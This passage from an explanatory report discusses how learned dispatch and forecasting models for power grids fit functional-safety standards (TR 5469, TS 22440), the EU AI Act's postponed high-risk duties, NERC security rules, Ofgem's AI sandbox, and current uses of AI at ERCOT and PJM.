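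Staff can also trust a learned system too little. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to models being hard to interpret, and hopes that methods for explaining their decisions will help. A certificate makes such explanations less necessary for judging cost and feasibility. An explanation could still help an operator who has to tell a generator's owner why its output changed, but it would be weak evidence of safety. TR 5469 points out that understanding part of a network does not justify calling it safe, since the unexplained parts can still change the decision.

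### Functional-safety standards

TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used, from level A, where it is part of a safety-related system, to level D, where it cannot affect the safety function. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system acts. A dispatch network whose proposals go through a checker seems to fit level C, because its mistakes determine how often the fallback runs.

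Moving to level D would make approval much easier. TR 5469 also classifies AI technology by how well engineers can assess it, and deep neural networks usually fall into the two classes that are harder to assess. For the hardest class, it lists no adequate methods at levels A to C. At level D, the established methods for ordinary equipment are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning during operation, which would suit an operator who retrains often. To argue for level D, the operator would have to run the fallback independently of the network and keep the network away from the checker's data. The operator would also have to show that the choice among accepted schedules cannot endanger the real grid, which may be the hardest part.

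TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional-safety standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The planned first part includes requirements for using conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. The checker and fallback in dispatch have this role, as do the aircraft monitors that ASTM F3269 covers. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

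### Energy rules in Europe and North America

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but were postponed by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

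Lewis Silkin adds that not every AI system in these areas counts as high-risk. A learned monitor that decides whether a line is overloaded looks more like a safety component than a dispatch network does when a conventional checker tests its proposals. A learned forecast that determines how much reserve to hold could be harder to classify. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An operator would need to apply the final version to its own design.

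In North America, the reliability organization NERC sets security standards for the computers that run the grid. ERCOT writes that some definitions in these standards may need to be revised before operators can use cloud computing for protected systems. It also warns that data used for critical decisions may need stronger security and backup. A hybrid dispatch system could avoid part of the problem by training its neural network outside the protected system on artificial demand patterns, then running the network, the checker and the solver inside it. The grid model used for training might still be sensitive.

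In June 2026, Britain's energy regulator decided to set up a 12-month pilot for testing such systems separately from live operations (Ofgem, *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome*, 2026). Ofgem planned to open applications in late autumn 2026, start testing in early 2027 and publish lessons by the end of 2027. Energy companies must lead the projects, with technology firms and universities as partners.

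Taking part does not amount to regulatory approval. Respondents to the consultation wanted tests to cover complete workflows, not just models, and to use artificial data for rare situations. For a dispatch system, such a test could combine a frozen sensor, a rejected proposal and a slow solver in the same hour. It would show whether the system copes when these events coincide, but not how often they coincide on a real grid.

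### What grid operators use today

Public accounts from two large American operators suggest that learned components entered grid operation mainly through forecasting and analysis. In August 2025, ERCOT listed its battery and load forecasts among its current uses of AI, along with a tool it was developing to find the input errors behind strange prices. It did not list a learned model that proposes dispatch schedules. PJM, which runs a large market in the eastern United States, was also still exploring AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes from that experience that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

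ERCOT listed faster optimal power flow as a possible future use. Its current calculations are so slow that it has to limit how many studies it runs in real time, and it hopes machine learning would allow more. The entry does not describe how ERCOT would check the results. This use suits the design better than dispatch does, because the measured speedups apply to large batches of similar problems. A checker could send doubtful cases to the conventional solver. If some took too long, ERCOT would complete fewer studies but would still issue its dispatch schedule on time.
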